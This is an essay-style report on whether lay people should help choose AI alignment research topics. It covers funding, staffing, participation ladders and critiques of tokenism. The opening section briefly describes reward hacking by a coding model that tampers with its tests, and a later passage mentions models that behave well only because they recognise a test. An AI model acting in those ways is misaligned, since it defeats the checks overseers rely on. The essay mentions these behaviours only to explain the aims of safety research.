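# Can lay participation improve the research agenda of AI alignment?

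## Who chooses what alignment researchers work on

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect when they do not. Much of it addresses a problem with training: developers reward a model for outputs that score well, but the score only approximates what they want. A coding model that is rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to tamper with the tests and leave the program broken. Some researchers look for training methods that close this gap. Others build monitors that watch an AI agent at work on a computer network and raise an alarm if it misbehaves, or examine a model's internal computations for signs that its answers differ from its own conclusions. The field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that technical AI safety, a somewhat wider category, had about 600 full-time staff, twice as many as in 2022, and that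 another 500 people worked full-time in non-technical AI safety.

A developer or funder that wants the public's view can ask what values a model should follow (for instance, how far a chatbot should go along with a user who wants to do something risky), which risks matter most, or what researchers should study. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A person who ranks deception by AI systems as the gravest danger has not said whether funding should go to monitoring, new training methods or better tests. AI companies have asked the public about values more than once, and a few researchers specialise in the question. *Aligned to who?*, an entry in an online review of the field, estimates that 5 to 15 full-time staff work on technical ways of respecting the plurality of human values.

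People without research training have helped choose what medical researchers study for over thirty years, but asking the public what to study is rarer in AI. One route in medicine since 2004 has been the James Lind Alliance, a British body that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on unanswered research questions. This report asks whether something similar could improve alignment's research agenda, meaning the set of questions that get money, staff and computing power. A published list of priorities, such as the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, is not an agenda in this sense, because a topic can be listed for years while nobody has the means to work on it.

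### How the agenda takes shape at present

No single body sets the agenda. At AI companies, executives and research directors decide how many people and how much computing power to assign to safety work, and outsiders have only rough numbers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that AI safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on that column, gives the tally as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The tally uses no definition of a safety role, so it may well mix alignment researchers with policy and content-safety staff.

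Computing power is the other scarce resource, because experiments on large models use a lot of it. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems took about 12%. A single week may not be typical, and we would need other companies' figures to judge whether 6% is high or low.

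Companies also form and dissolve teams as their strategies change. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026) describes several such changes at OpenAI. The company formed a "superalignment" team in July 2023 to work on systems more intelligent than people, and dissolved it in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, complained that computing power and resources had gone to product teams. A successor group, Mission Alignment, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026, when OpenAI spread its six members across research and product teams. After the head of safety systems left in July 2026, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under one vice-president for research and safety. Chen said the aim was to consider safety earlier in decisions about models and releases.

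Companies' publications give some idea of the questions their researchers work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five large companies and six American universities, using 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a set of 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025. It found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before a model's release. Papers are an incomplete record, since companies leave some of their work unpublished, but the finding is relevant to lay participation because most people encounter an AI system only after its release.

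Philanthropic funders direct much of the work outside the companies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. That would match its 2025 spending on all causes, which *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts at over $1 billion. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

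A funder also shapes the agenda before any proposal arrives, by issuing calls for research on stated subjects. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a training placement at one such funder. Trainees may draft a section of a future call under a mentor's guidance, after a long literature review and conversations with many people outside the organisation. They also interview external experts about possible new projects. One of the mentors, Jake Mendel, was a research scientist at an AI safety organisation before becoming a grantmaker.

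Other calls are narrower or smaller. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, offered grants of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in another. Schmidt Sciences also managed a joint call on the safety of many interacting AI systems. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) capped funding under that call at $1 million per project. Companies also issue calls. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service and listed research directions its staff found promising. One was whether further training can make a model better at defending computer systems without making it much better at attacking them.

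Much of the philanthropic money comes from the industry under study. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, names the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading laboratories as funders, and suspects that the philanthropists Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on their valuations. Both articles show that the money comes from few sources, but neither shows that donors' investments have influenced the choice of topics.

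In principle, government institutes are the public's most obvious route into the agenda. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, leads a grant fund, which its page *The Alignment Project* describes as a coalition of government, industry and philanthropy. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported over 800 applications from 42 countries, so more than nine in ten were rejected. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported at the launch that the advisory board included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser,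 as well as Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member.

The fund's call sets two broad challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and designing systems that do not attempt them. Within these challenges, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* groups questions by academic discipline, and refers applicants who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the research organisation Redwood Research. The institute acknowledges that it describes some areas more fully mainly because it and its collaborators have worked on them. The group of people and organisations involved is small and closely connected. Geoffrey Irving, whom the UK government quoted as the institute's chief scientist when it announced the fund, now leads Resolution, a new alignment organisation to which Coefficient Giving has approved a $160 million grant. That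 grant is more than four times the fund's entire first round, and the institute considers a similar round unlikely in 2026.

Researchers still have some freedom to choose their work. The British fund accepts proposals on problems missing from its list, and a scientist with a strong record can often persuade a funder to back a new idea. But Braun (2026) complains in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives work against ambitious research. Insiders can also disagree widely about which research is worth doing. In a reply, another forum member, Buck, says that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, was probably bad for the field because the people who did it could have done something more useful.

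None of these bodies describes a formal role for lay people in choosing alignment research. The nearest thing to an outside check is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally has the authority to elect a majority of the company's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They are outsiders to the company but hardly a cross-section of the public, and they elect directors rather than choose research topics. The company's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters before the shareholders. Funders and laboratories may also consult lay people informally without publishing that they do.

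### Who counts as lay

A lay participant is someone who takes part in a decision about research without being a researcher in that field, so a heart surgeon is a lay participant on a panel about alignment. The term also covers people with very different reasons for taking part.

An affected person brings lived experience of a condition or a technology. In medicine, this person is usually a patient or carer. For AI, it might be a benefits claimant whose case an algorithm misjudged, or a parent whose child has come to depend on a chatbot. Randomly chosen citizens are useful because they have no special stake and no organisation to answer to, and because a group chosen by lottery can resemble the population. An organised advocate works for a charity, union or campaign, knows the subject and has time to follow it, but speaks for people who may not have agreed to the message.

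The choice of participants affects what research people ask for. *Public involvement in health research systems* (Miller, Patton and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 45 papers and policy reports. These sources associated patients with research that could improve health and care, and communities, especially disadvantaged ones, with research on inequality and the social causes of illness. General or "disinterested" members of the public appeared only occasionally. Most of the scholarly papers were commentary, so the review shows how people in the field think about these groups more than how the groups behave.

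### From being informed to deciding

People can take part in a decision without having any influence over it. The standard way to describe degrees of participation comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on federal anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes to arrange participation in eight rungs, according to how much power citizens have over the result. The research funding counterparts in the table are illustrations. A grant panel is the group that scores proposals and so largely decides which ones get money.

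| Rung | Meaning in Arnstein's article | Possible counterpart in research funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use a rubber-stamp committee to win support | A funder advertises a public panel that never sees the budget |
| 2. Therapy | Officials set out to cure the participants | A laboratory runs sessions to calm people's fears of AI |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | A laboratory publishes its spending on safety |
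| 4. Consultation | People give views, with no assurance that these will count | A funder surveys the public before writing a call |
| 5. Placation | People advise, and officials keep the right to decide | Two lay members join an advisory board |
| 6. Partnership | People negotiate with those in power | Lay members and researchers jointly settle a call's topics |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats | Lay members have a majority on a grant panel |
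| 8. Citizen control | Citizens manage the programme | A lay-run body holds the budget and commissions researchers |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Tokenism is visible involvement that has no effect on decisions. By this scheme, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which offers figures to the public on the use of computing power and the oversight of AI agents, is informing, one of the tokenism rungs.

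Two examples in Arnstein's 1969 article are relevant to research. Surveys in poor neighbourhoods repeatedly found that mothers wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein suggested that playgrounds might have ranked lower if the women had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. A survey about alignment research could go wrong in the same way. The other example is more encouraging. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. Consultation changed the plan here, although it is a rung that Arnstein counts as tokenism.

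Arnstein acknowledged that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. She also noted that the ladder omits the obstacles to citizens gaining power, including officials' resistance to sharing it and poor communities' lack of organisation and technical knowledge. Because the ladder measures only who decides, it can't show whether the decisions are good, which is the harder question for a research agenda.

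### Three positions

Some people think lay participation would improve the alignment research agenda. Others think it changes little unless lay people have actual power over money or decisions. A third group thinks researchers should continue to choose what they work on.

Evidence could help resolve some of the disagreement between these positions. It could show whether lay people ask for research that researchers would not have chosen anyway, and whether anyone then funds it. If someone does, the results need to be compared with what researchers would have studied and found without lay participation. Most of the measured results come from medicine, so people also disagree about whether they apply to a field that has no patients. Another disagreement is about how much influence AI companies and funders would give up in practice.

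## The case that lay people would improve the agenda

People who want wider participation in AI safety usually give several reasons at once. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University held the Columbia Convening in San Francisco, with more than 45 AI researchers, engineers and policy specialists. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), which followed the meeting, gives four reasons to involve more people. Collective input brings in knowledge, because "many valuable ideas are missed when ideation is limited to small, homogenous groups". It offsets bias, because institutions' incentives "often conflict with safety goals". It respects the democratic principle that people affected by AI systems should have a voice in developing and overseeing them. It also supports public laboratories and independent researchers, so that knowledge and influence are not concentrated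 in a few large companies.

Support for independent laboratories concerns who does the research more than who chooses it. Knowledge, incentives and consent are separate reasons for lay people to help choose it, and one can apply when another doesn't. Patients with nothing new to tell researchers about their disease may still have a right to a say in how a public body spends money on it. A company might learn a great deal from its customers without owing them a vote.

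### Problems that researchers have not noticed

People who use an AI system, or live with its decisions, see failures that the people who study it may never hear about. François and colleagues cite hospitals that use speech-to-text tools to record consultations. Researchers found racial commentary, violent rhetoric and made-up treatments in the records. A patient who reads such a record will know at once that the treatment never took place. Failures are harder to find and contest when they harm people who never used the system, such as an asylum seeker whose application depends on a faulty machine translation. François and colleagues accept that existing lists of AI risks probably over-represent developers' views.

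Studies in medicine have measured gaps between the questions patients want answered and the ones researchers study, and AIDS activists knew things about living through a drug trial that its designers did not. Lay people could improve the alignment agenda in the same way only if they know of a problem that researchers have missed. The problem must also need research to solve it. A hospital with a bad transcription tool, for example, could just stop using it. And there must be no easier way to pass the information on, such as an incident reporting system.

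Lay people can notice some alignment failures but not others. Someone who works with coding agents all day can report that an agent claimed to have finished a task when it had not. But nobody can tell from experience that a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test, since it looks the same as a model that always behaves well. Lay knowledge is therefore most useful for failures that already happen in use, whereas Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research increasingly concentrates on the period before release.

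Some advocates go further and hold that a mixed group will solve problems better than a group of the most able people. Hong and Page (2004) gave this idea a mathematical form in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*. In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value V(x), and exactly one solution, x\*, is the best. A solver starts from some solution and applies its own search method until it can find nothing better. Its ability is the average value of the solutions where it stops, taken over all starting points. A group works as a relay: when one member gets stuck, another carries on from there, and the group stops only when no member can improve the solution. Hong and Page made four main assumptions:

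- Every solver judges value correctly and never moves to a worse solution.
- No solver reaches x\* from every starting point.
- For every solution except x\*, at least one solver in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver in the pool has higher ability than all the others.

The theorem concerns candidates drawn at random from the pool, where the same kind of solver can come up repeatedly. With probability 1, there are numbers N and N₁, with N smaller than N₁, such that N randomly drawn solvers outperform the N ablest of N₁ candidates. This is because, if there are enough candidates, the N ablest are all copies of the single best solver and get stuck in the same places. A large enough random group contains every kind of solver, so someone can always make the next improvement until the group reaches x\*. Hong and Page also ran simulations in which ten random solvers beat the ten ablest by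 about two points on a 100-point scale.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised both the theorem and its uses. The theorem fails as stated if two solutions can have the same value, because the group may then move back and forth between them and never reach x\*. She considered the repaired version trivial because it compares a group containing every kind of solver, including the ablest, with many copies of one solver. She also attributed the simulation results to randomness and objected to people citing the original paper as mathematical proof that diversity is beneficial. Singer defended the original interpretation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). But *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) found that the result depends on how randomly the values are scattered.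 When similar solutions have similar values, so that skill in one part of the problem carries over to another, a group of the ablest solvers can do better than a diverse one.

Even if Thompson is wrong about the mathematics, the model fits the choice of a research agenda poorly. Its solvers all agree on which solution is better and recognise it on sight, whereas people who argue over what to study often disagree about which option is better. In the model, a member also helps only by improving on a solution that everyone else considers finished. That condition gives a fair reason to add a security engineer or a psychologist to a panel of machine-learning researchers, but a weak reason to add people chosen by lot.

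### Incentives that pull research off course

Researchers build their careers on publications and companies earn their income from products, and both prefer problems that familiar methods can handle. They can be rewarded for answering a question even if nobody needed the answer.

In *Avoidable Waste in the Production and Reporting of Research Evidence* (2009), Iain Chalmers, a founder of the James Lind Alliance, and Paul Glasziou, a researcher and general practitioner, argue that medical research benefits patients only if it passes four stages. The question has to matter to patients and clinicians, the study has to be well designed, the researchers have to publish it in full, and the report has to be unbiased and usable. A failure at any stage wastes the investment, so even a flawless trial is wasted if its question doesn't matter to patients and clinicians.

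Chalmers and Glasziou are best known for estimating that more than 85% of investment in medical research is wasted. This figure excludes waste from badly chosen questions, so it does not measure the waste caused by not consulting patients. It covers the three later stages of research, each of which they estimated loses roughly half, leaving 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. They gave no percentage for any additional waste from the choice of questions, but they pointed to studies of low-priority questions, studies that ignored important outcomes, and agendas set without patients and clinicians.

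AI shows signs of a similar pull. According to François and colleagues, developers' safety work typically consists of narrow measures, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs. Their main advantage is that they fit existing practice, and a team can often add them without changing how it builds the system. The participants catalogued safety filters for open models and found that most filters built on language models worked only in English or a few languages. They also found no open benchmark specifically for testing a model's child safety. A parent, or someone who speaks only Hindi, might well have made these gaps a top priority.

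The example supports the claim that safety work can drift away from people's needs, but experts found these gaps without a lay panel. Ignorance only partly caused the gaps. Laws against possessing abuse images also make it hard to share the data that child-safety research needs, and a vote for more research would not change those laws.

The incentives argument works only if rewards lead researchers away from what people need. Sometimes rewards lead them towards it. A company that sells an AI agent will lose customers if the agent deletes their files, so companies already fund some alignment research for profit. Incentives do the most harm when the victim is not a customer. François and colleagues compare this with cars, where safety standards may protect only the driver or pedestrians too, and a design that attracts buyers can endanger everyone else on the road.

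Lay people must also be free of these incentives and able to counteract them. Citizens chosen by lot are usually free of them, though organised advocates may not be. But a funder could correct some distortions without lay members, for example by paying for unfashionable work or hiring reviewers from outside the field.

### Consent to an agenda that affects everyone

Some advocates would object to researchers choosing the agenda alone even if the researchers had all the knowledge they needed and no bad incentives, because the consequences of the choice fall on everyone. On this view, an excellent agenda can still lack legitimacy. The argument does not predict better research results, so evidence about results cannot refute it. It supports the claim that lay people would *improve* the agenda only if legitimacy counts as an improvement.

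This argument assumes that decisions about research need consent. A sceptic might say that studying how to detect deception imposes nothing on anyone, and that the public should have a say when a company releases a system or a parliament regulates it. An advocate might answer that by then it is too late to choose which dangers researchers have learned to prevent. The argument also assumes that participants can speak for people who are absent, which is easier to defend for a representative sample than for a few volunteers.

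The philosopher Philip Kitcher worked out the fullest version of this idea in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, sets out the reasoning. Science does not seek every truth, only significant ones, and what counts as significant depends on people's concerns and circumstances. Researchers can say how to answer a question, but this gives them no special authority on whose concerns matter. Kitcher was troubled by the "10/90 gap", the claim that only 10% of spending on health research went to the diseases behind 90% of the world's burden of disease. To call this wrong, one needs a standard for a good agenda. Kitcher knew of no way to add up individuals' interests into a collective good, and proposed to ask what citizens would decide in ideal conditions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review of the book,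 gives the later steps of the procedure:

1. People start with different preferences about research. They learn what each line of work might reveal and what use it might have, and revise their preferences accordingly. Kitcher calls the results "tutored preferences".
2. They discuss the options and adjust again out of respect for one another's needs. They aim for a consensus on which issues to address and how much weight each should have.
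3. Impartial experts estimate the chances that research would deliver the outcomes people want.
4. A disinterested arbitrator uses these estimates and the agreed weights to draw up several possible agendas.
5. The participants vote for the agenda that best reflects the community's wishes.

A parent might enter such a process wanting all alignment money spent on stopping chatbots from encouraging self-harm. After learning that AI agents also run unattended on hospital networks, and hearing from a nurse who works with one, the parent might agree to split the money between the two problems. Experts would then say which problem research is more likely to make progress on, and the parent would choose among budgets that reflect their answer.

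Science is "well-ordered", in Kitcher's term, if its agenda matches what this procedure would produce, whether or not anyone carries it out. Kitcher opposed setting the agenda by ordinary majority vote because it risked a "tyranny of the ignorant", so a lay panel that votes after a short briefing would not satisfy the ideal. Kitcher extended the ideal beyond the research agenda in a later book, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Science in a Democratic Society*.

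The most damaging objection is that nobody knows what the ideal citizens would choose. Larroulet Philippi's *Well-Ordered Science* argues that we therefore can't use the ideal to judge a real agenda. Kitcher had told earlier critics not to confuse an ideal with the means of reaching it. Larroulet Philippi's *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* replies that this distinction doesn't remove the difficulty, because we can aim for an ideal without knowing how to reach it, but not without knowing what it is. *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science* adds that Kitcher paid too little attention to how commerce has changed the way research is organised, which is a serious gap for AI alignment because much of its research happens inside companies.

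Keren asks why an imaginary democratic procedure should have any authority. Taking part in real decisions may make people better citizens, but an imagined discussion has no such effect. Real voting may also pick better policies than other methods. We could define an imagined vote as one that always picks the best policy, but we would be bad at predicting its result. Keren also denies that equality requires a collective decision about everything. If people have a right to their own property, a vote, real or ideal, should not determine how they use it.

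Much of this criticism does not apply to actual lay participation. If nobody can work out by reasoning alone what informed citizens would want, that is a reason to inform some citizens and ask them. The objection about property is harder to answer, because private donors and companies pay for most of the alignment research described so far. The argument from consent is stronger where the money comes from taxpayers, as some of the UK AI Security Institute's does. An advocate who wants a public vote on a philanthropist's grants has to show that the risks to everyone else outweigh the donor's right to choose.

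### What advocates in AI ask for

Advocates of participation in AI draw on all three arguments, but most of them ask for a say over something other than research. The difference matters because a group that is good at one task may be bad at another. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, a forum post by a supporter of such assemblies, makes this point. It proposes that assemblies decide which values and risks society accepts, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later judge whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents. Choosing a research agenda involves both kinds of work, because it requires deciding which harms matter most and judging which line of research could prevent them. Kitcher's procedure divides the work in much the same way.

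The Columbia Convening came closest to research, because its participants drew up a research agenda. François and colleagues call the agenda "community-informed", but the community consisted of experts and practitioners. The agenda includes public participation as a topic to investigate, specifically where in building and deploying AI outside input could improve safety tools. The possible points include training data, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), incident reports and the guidelines that shape a model's answers. Incident reports could alert researchers to a new problem, but the people who file them would not decide whether anyone works on it.

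Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, treat AI systems as parts of larger systems that include people and institutions. Their proposals grew out of conversations between researchers and practitioners, mostly at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley, and they dropped ideas that found little support among the participants. The proposals include testing by experiment which forms of deliberation lead people to robust agreement, and requiring feedback from diverse stakeholders before a developer deploys a powerful system. To avoid "democracy washing", they want deliberation to have "real power and control over AI governance decisions". The power they ask for is over how society governs AI, and specialists chose the research that would support it.

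The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to build public participation into international AI governance. Its white paper is dated 6 July 2026, when the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened, and has authors from the University of Sheffield, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two other organisations (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). The executive summary, reproduced in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, argues mainly from consent, claiming that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash without meaningful public involvement. It also argues from knowledge, claiming that evidence about AI often lags behind its effects and leaves out much of the world's population. The white paper recommends that leaders create "docking points" where international bodies would consider the results of public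 deliberation, and that funders pay for community assemblies. The summary does not mention research priorities. In September 2026 the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for such assemblies, so a funder that wanted them to consider a question about research would probably have had time to propose one.

Others want the public to set AI's rules or own part of the industry. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for a global assembly and democratic power over AI's "rules, goals, profits, and ownership". Public control of goals could in principle extend to research. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, used Hong and Page's theorem to defend democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a three-tier global consultation on what AI is for. AI models would interview people around the world, participants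 would then talk online, and local and national assemblies would lead up to a global one. The result would be a constitution for AI with moral but not legal force. As evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate, Landemore cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, who chose values for the model rather than questions for its researchers.

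*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), a September essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, compares the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag and eat for days, but each is tempted to chase a hare if the others seem likely to leave. The stag is a slower pace that allows time to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead over rivals. Companies and countries would therefore slow down if they trusted one another to do the same. Outside evaluators could check who is keeping to the pace, but Landemore and Tang doubt that a rival would trust evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments. A slower pace would give alignment researchers more time before the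 next generation of models arrives, but the people who now set the research agenda would still decide how to use that time.

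## The case that participation changes little without power

A laboratory could invite lay people to discuss alignment research every month and still study what it would have studied without them. Critics of participation expect this to be the usual result. Most accept that patients or chatbot users know useful things, but they think an organisation will act on this knowledge only when it suits it to, unless the participants have some power over the organisation, such as a vote, a veto, a share of the budget or a legal right to be consulted first. Arnstein argued that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful claim to have considered all sides while only some sides benefit. If so, participation in AI could do harm as well as waste time, because a company could cite its meetings as proof that the public supports its plans.

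### How an organiser keeps control

Control over a research agenda begins with choosing the question. Lay people asked to rank six alignment projects have no way to say that the laboratory should spend the money on investigating incidents instead, or train its next model more slowly. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. None of the ten described setting a system's objectives together with its users or other people it affected. Nearly all said their own management or a client had imposed the objectives. Outsiders mostly came in later to test prototypes, when they could still change the interface but not the system's purpose.

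Organisers also choose who takes part. *From tokenism to empowerment* (Ocloo and Matthews, 2016), a review of patient involvement in healthcare, describes organisations that handpick one or two "acquiescent" patients for a committee. Other organisations let professionals stand in for the public. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) analyses 22 documents about three American public-sector technologies, including an Allegheny County tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county called community engagement a priority and counted six meetings about the project. Its evaluation listed the people consulted as staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions the scored families as participants, although the advocacy groups may have spoken for some of them.

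Organisers can then filter the answers, sometimes deliberately. One of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Answers can also get lost when everyone acts in good faith, which Pandey and Saxena call the "legibility trap". An institution has to document participation, and it can record attendance figures and coded comments but not an objection to the whole project. In Detroit, the activist Tawana Petty told the city council that police were using facial recognition on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilmember explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council renewed the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council reduced a charge of racial injustice to one preference among others, though the council may have understood the charge and disagreed. An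 alignment panel could face the same problem if a member said that nobody should build the next model, since this doesn't answer a question about research priorities.

Even if lay participants' answers reach the organiser undistorted, the organiser usually still makes the decision. In *Power to the people*, Green (2016) asked whether power had shifted at the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the leading funder of applied health research in the UK. All its funding panels had lay members, and nearly 700 members of the public helped review applications in 2013/14, but most of the funded projects still came from researchers' own ideas or followed government priorities. One regional advice service supported 672 full applications to national funders over about seven years. Patients or other service users led only a handful of these, and only one won funding. That success rate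 may be no worse than usual, so the small number of applications they led matters more than the single success.

Finally, participants who depend on the organiser have a reason to moderate their demands. A patient charity that lives on a funder's grants could lose those grants, as well as its committee seat, by being difficult. Ocloo and Matthews note that organisations are more welcoming to people who agree with them. Participants may also come to think like researchers without this pressure. Green cites a study of people with experience of cancer who worked with research panels, which found no one challenging the dominant scientific model. Training and familiarity had made them more like scientists as well as more credible to them. Some may have learned how trials work and sincerely agreed with the scientists.

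### When funders made involvement compulsory

The NIHR has required patient and public involvement, meaning research planned or carried out with patients or the public, for almost two decades. Gyopár, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *If the funders said to me that I have to dress in orange*, interviewed 15 researchers linked to an NIHR centre at Imperial College London about what involvement is like in practice. The title comes from a senior academic who said he involved patients because funders would reject any project that did not, and that he would also wear orange every day if they told him to.

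Only a minority of the interviewees gave funders' rules as their main motive, and one clinical research fellow said his team mainly wanted its research to be relevant. But seven of the 15 distinguished meaningful involvement from box-ticking done for funders. Funders' rules could lead to box-ticking because researchers often have six to eight weeks to write an application and need to consult patients before they have a grant to pay for the consultation. One interviewee described colleagues who remember the requirement just before the deadline and send patients an information sheet to look at.

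Involvement changed how some of the researchers carried out their studies. One team added therapy sessions and changed who could take part. There was much less sign that it changed what they studied. A clinical researcher said that patients had made her think differently about her research questions but had not changed the questions themselves, because those built on her earlier results. A laboratory scientist said that involvement had altered the wording of her projects but not the projects. A lay panel that arrives after alignment researchers have chosen their questions will probably have the same limited effect on the agenda.

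Gyopár and colleagues conclude that compulsory involvement inevitably leads to tokenism. That conclusion is too strong for a study of 15 interviews at one centre, with no comparison group of researchers whose funders make involvement optional. But the sample may also make involvement look better than it is. All the interviewees had previously received support from the centre's involvement team, and Gyopár and colleagues suspect that the interviewees understated their cynicism.

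Ocloo and Matthews see tokenism as part of a vicious cycle. Organisations are unsure why they are involving patients or how to do it well, so they do it badly and achieve little, which makes involvement look pointless. They trace much current practice to market research, where a company asks customers for feedback to improve its product. They recommend that health services move instead towards a democratic model, in which patients have a right to share in decisions. Their review was selective, so it is better evidence of how tokenism works than of how common it is.

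Madden and Speed (2017) are harsher in *Beware Zombies and Unicorns*, where they worry that much involvement in British health research is "busywork" that takes up time and distracts from politics. They compare it to a zombie because policymakers keep reviving it after it has failed, and to a unicorn because everyone discusses a successful version that nobody can find and copy. Their article is a commentary that they call a provocation, but it also makes the more specific criticism that each James Lind Alliance partnership deals with a single health problem and cannot consider whether that problem deserves the money more than another. A similar partnership on chatbots and mental health could rank questions within its subject but could not weigh them against research on monitoring AI agents.

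### Why critics expect the same in AI

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers early on about "participation-washing". They distinguish three things that people call participation:

- **Work:** people label images or solve website puzzles that help to train AI systems, often without pay or even knowing about it.
- **Consultation:** a company brings people in for a short project and makes no lasting commitment to them.
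- **Justice:** designers and communities form long partnerships for their mutual benefit.

Sloane and colleagues think companies will find the third kind of participation difficult because an AI company profits by using one product in many settings at little extra cost, but good participation has to suit each setting, so it costs money every time. The argument is weaker for a research agenda, since a single panel could advise on a whole funding call.

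Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, support participation but share some of these worries, although six of the seven worked at Google or DeepMind. They point out that British colonial governments ruled through local chiefs, which gave their rule an appearance of consent. They also argue that participation organised by a company cannot replace democratic politics. In their most encouraging example, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. The community then refused to share the recordings with companies and insisted that any technology built from them primarily benefit Māori people. It could set these terms because it owned recordings that companies wanted. Lay people have little to withhold from alignment researchers except their approval, which may be why critics worry so much about companies getting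 it for little in return.

Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, looked inside the companies. Between September 2022 and January 2023 they interviewed nine people who worked at commercial AI laboratories and three outside experts. The interviewees generally liked the idea of public participation but described several obstacles:

- It takes time, money and skills that most AI developers do not have.
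- Nobody in particular is responsible for it, and the staff who take it on get little recognition.
- Staff worry about exploiting participants, especially those from marginalised groups.
- Companies have little reason to publish what they did, and may regard their methods as trade secrets.
- It is hard to ask people about a general-purpose model when nobody knows how it will be used.

Groves and colleagues concluded that the resulting projects gave participants no power over decisions. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Another was interested in doing more participatory work but thought other research, such as making language models truthful, would take priority. This suggests that participation can compete with alignment research for resources, even when the staff support both.

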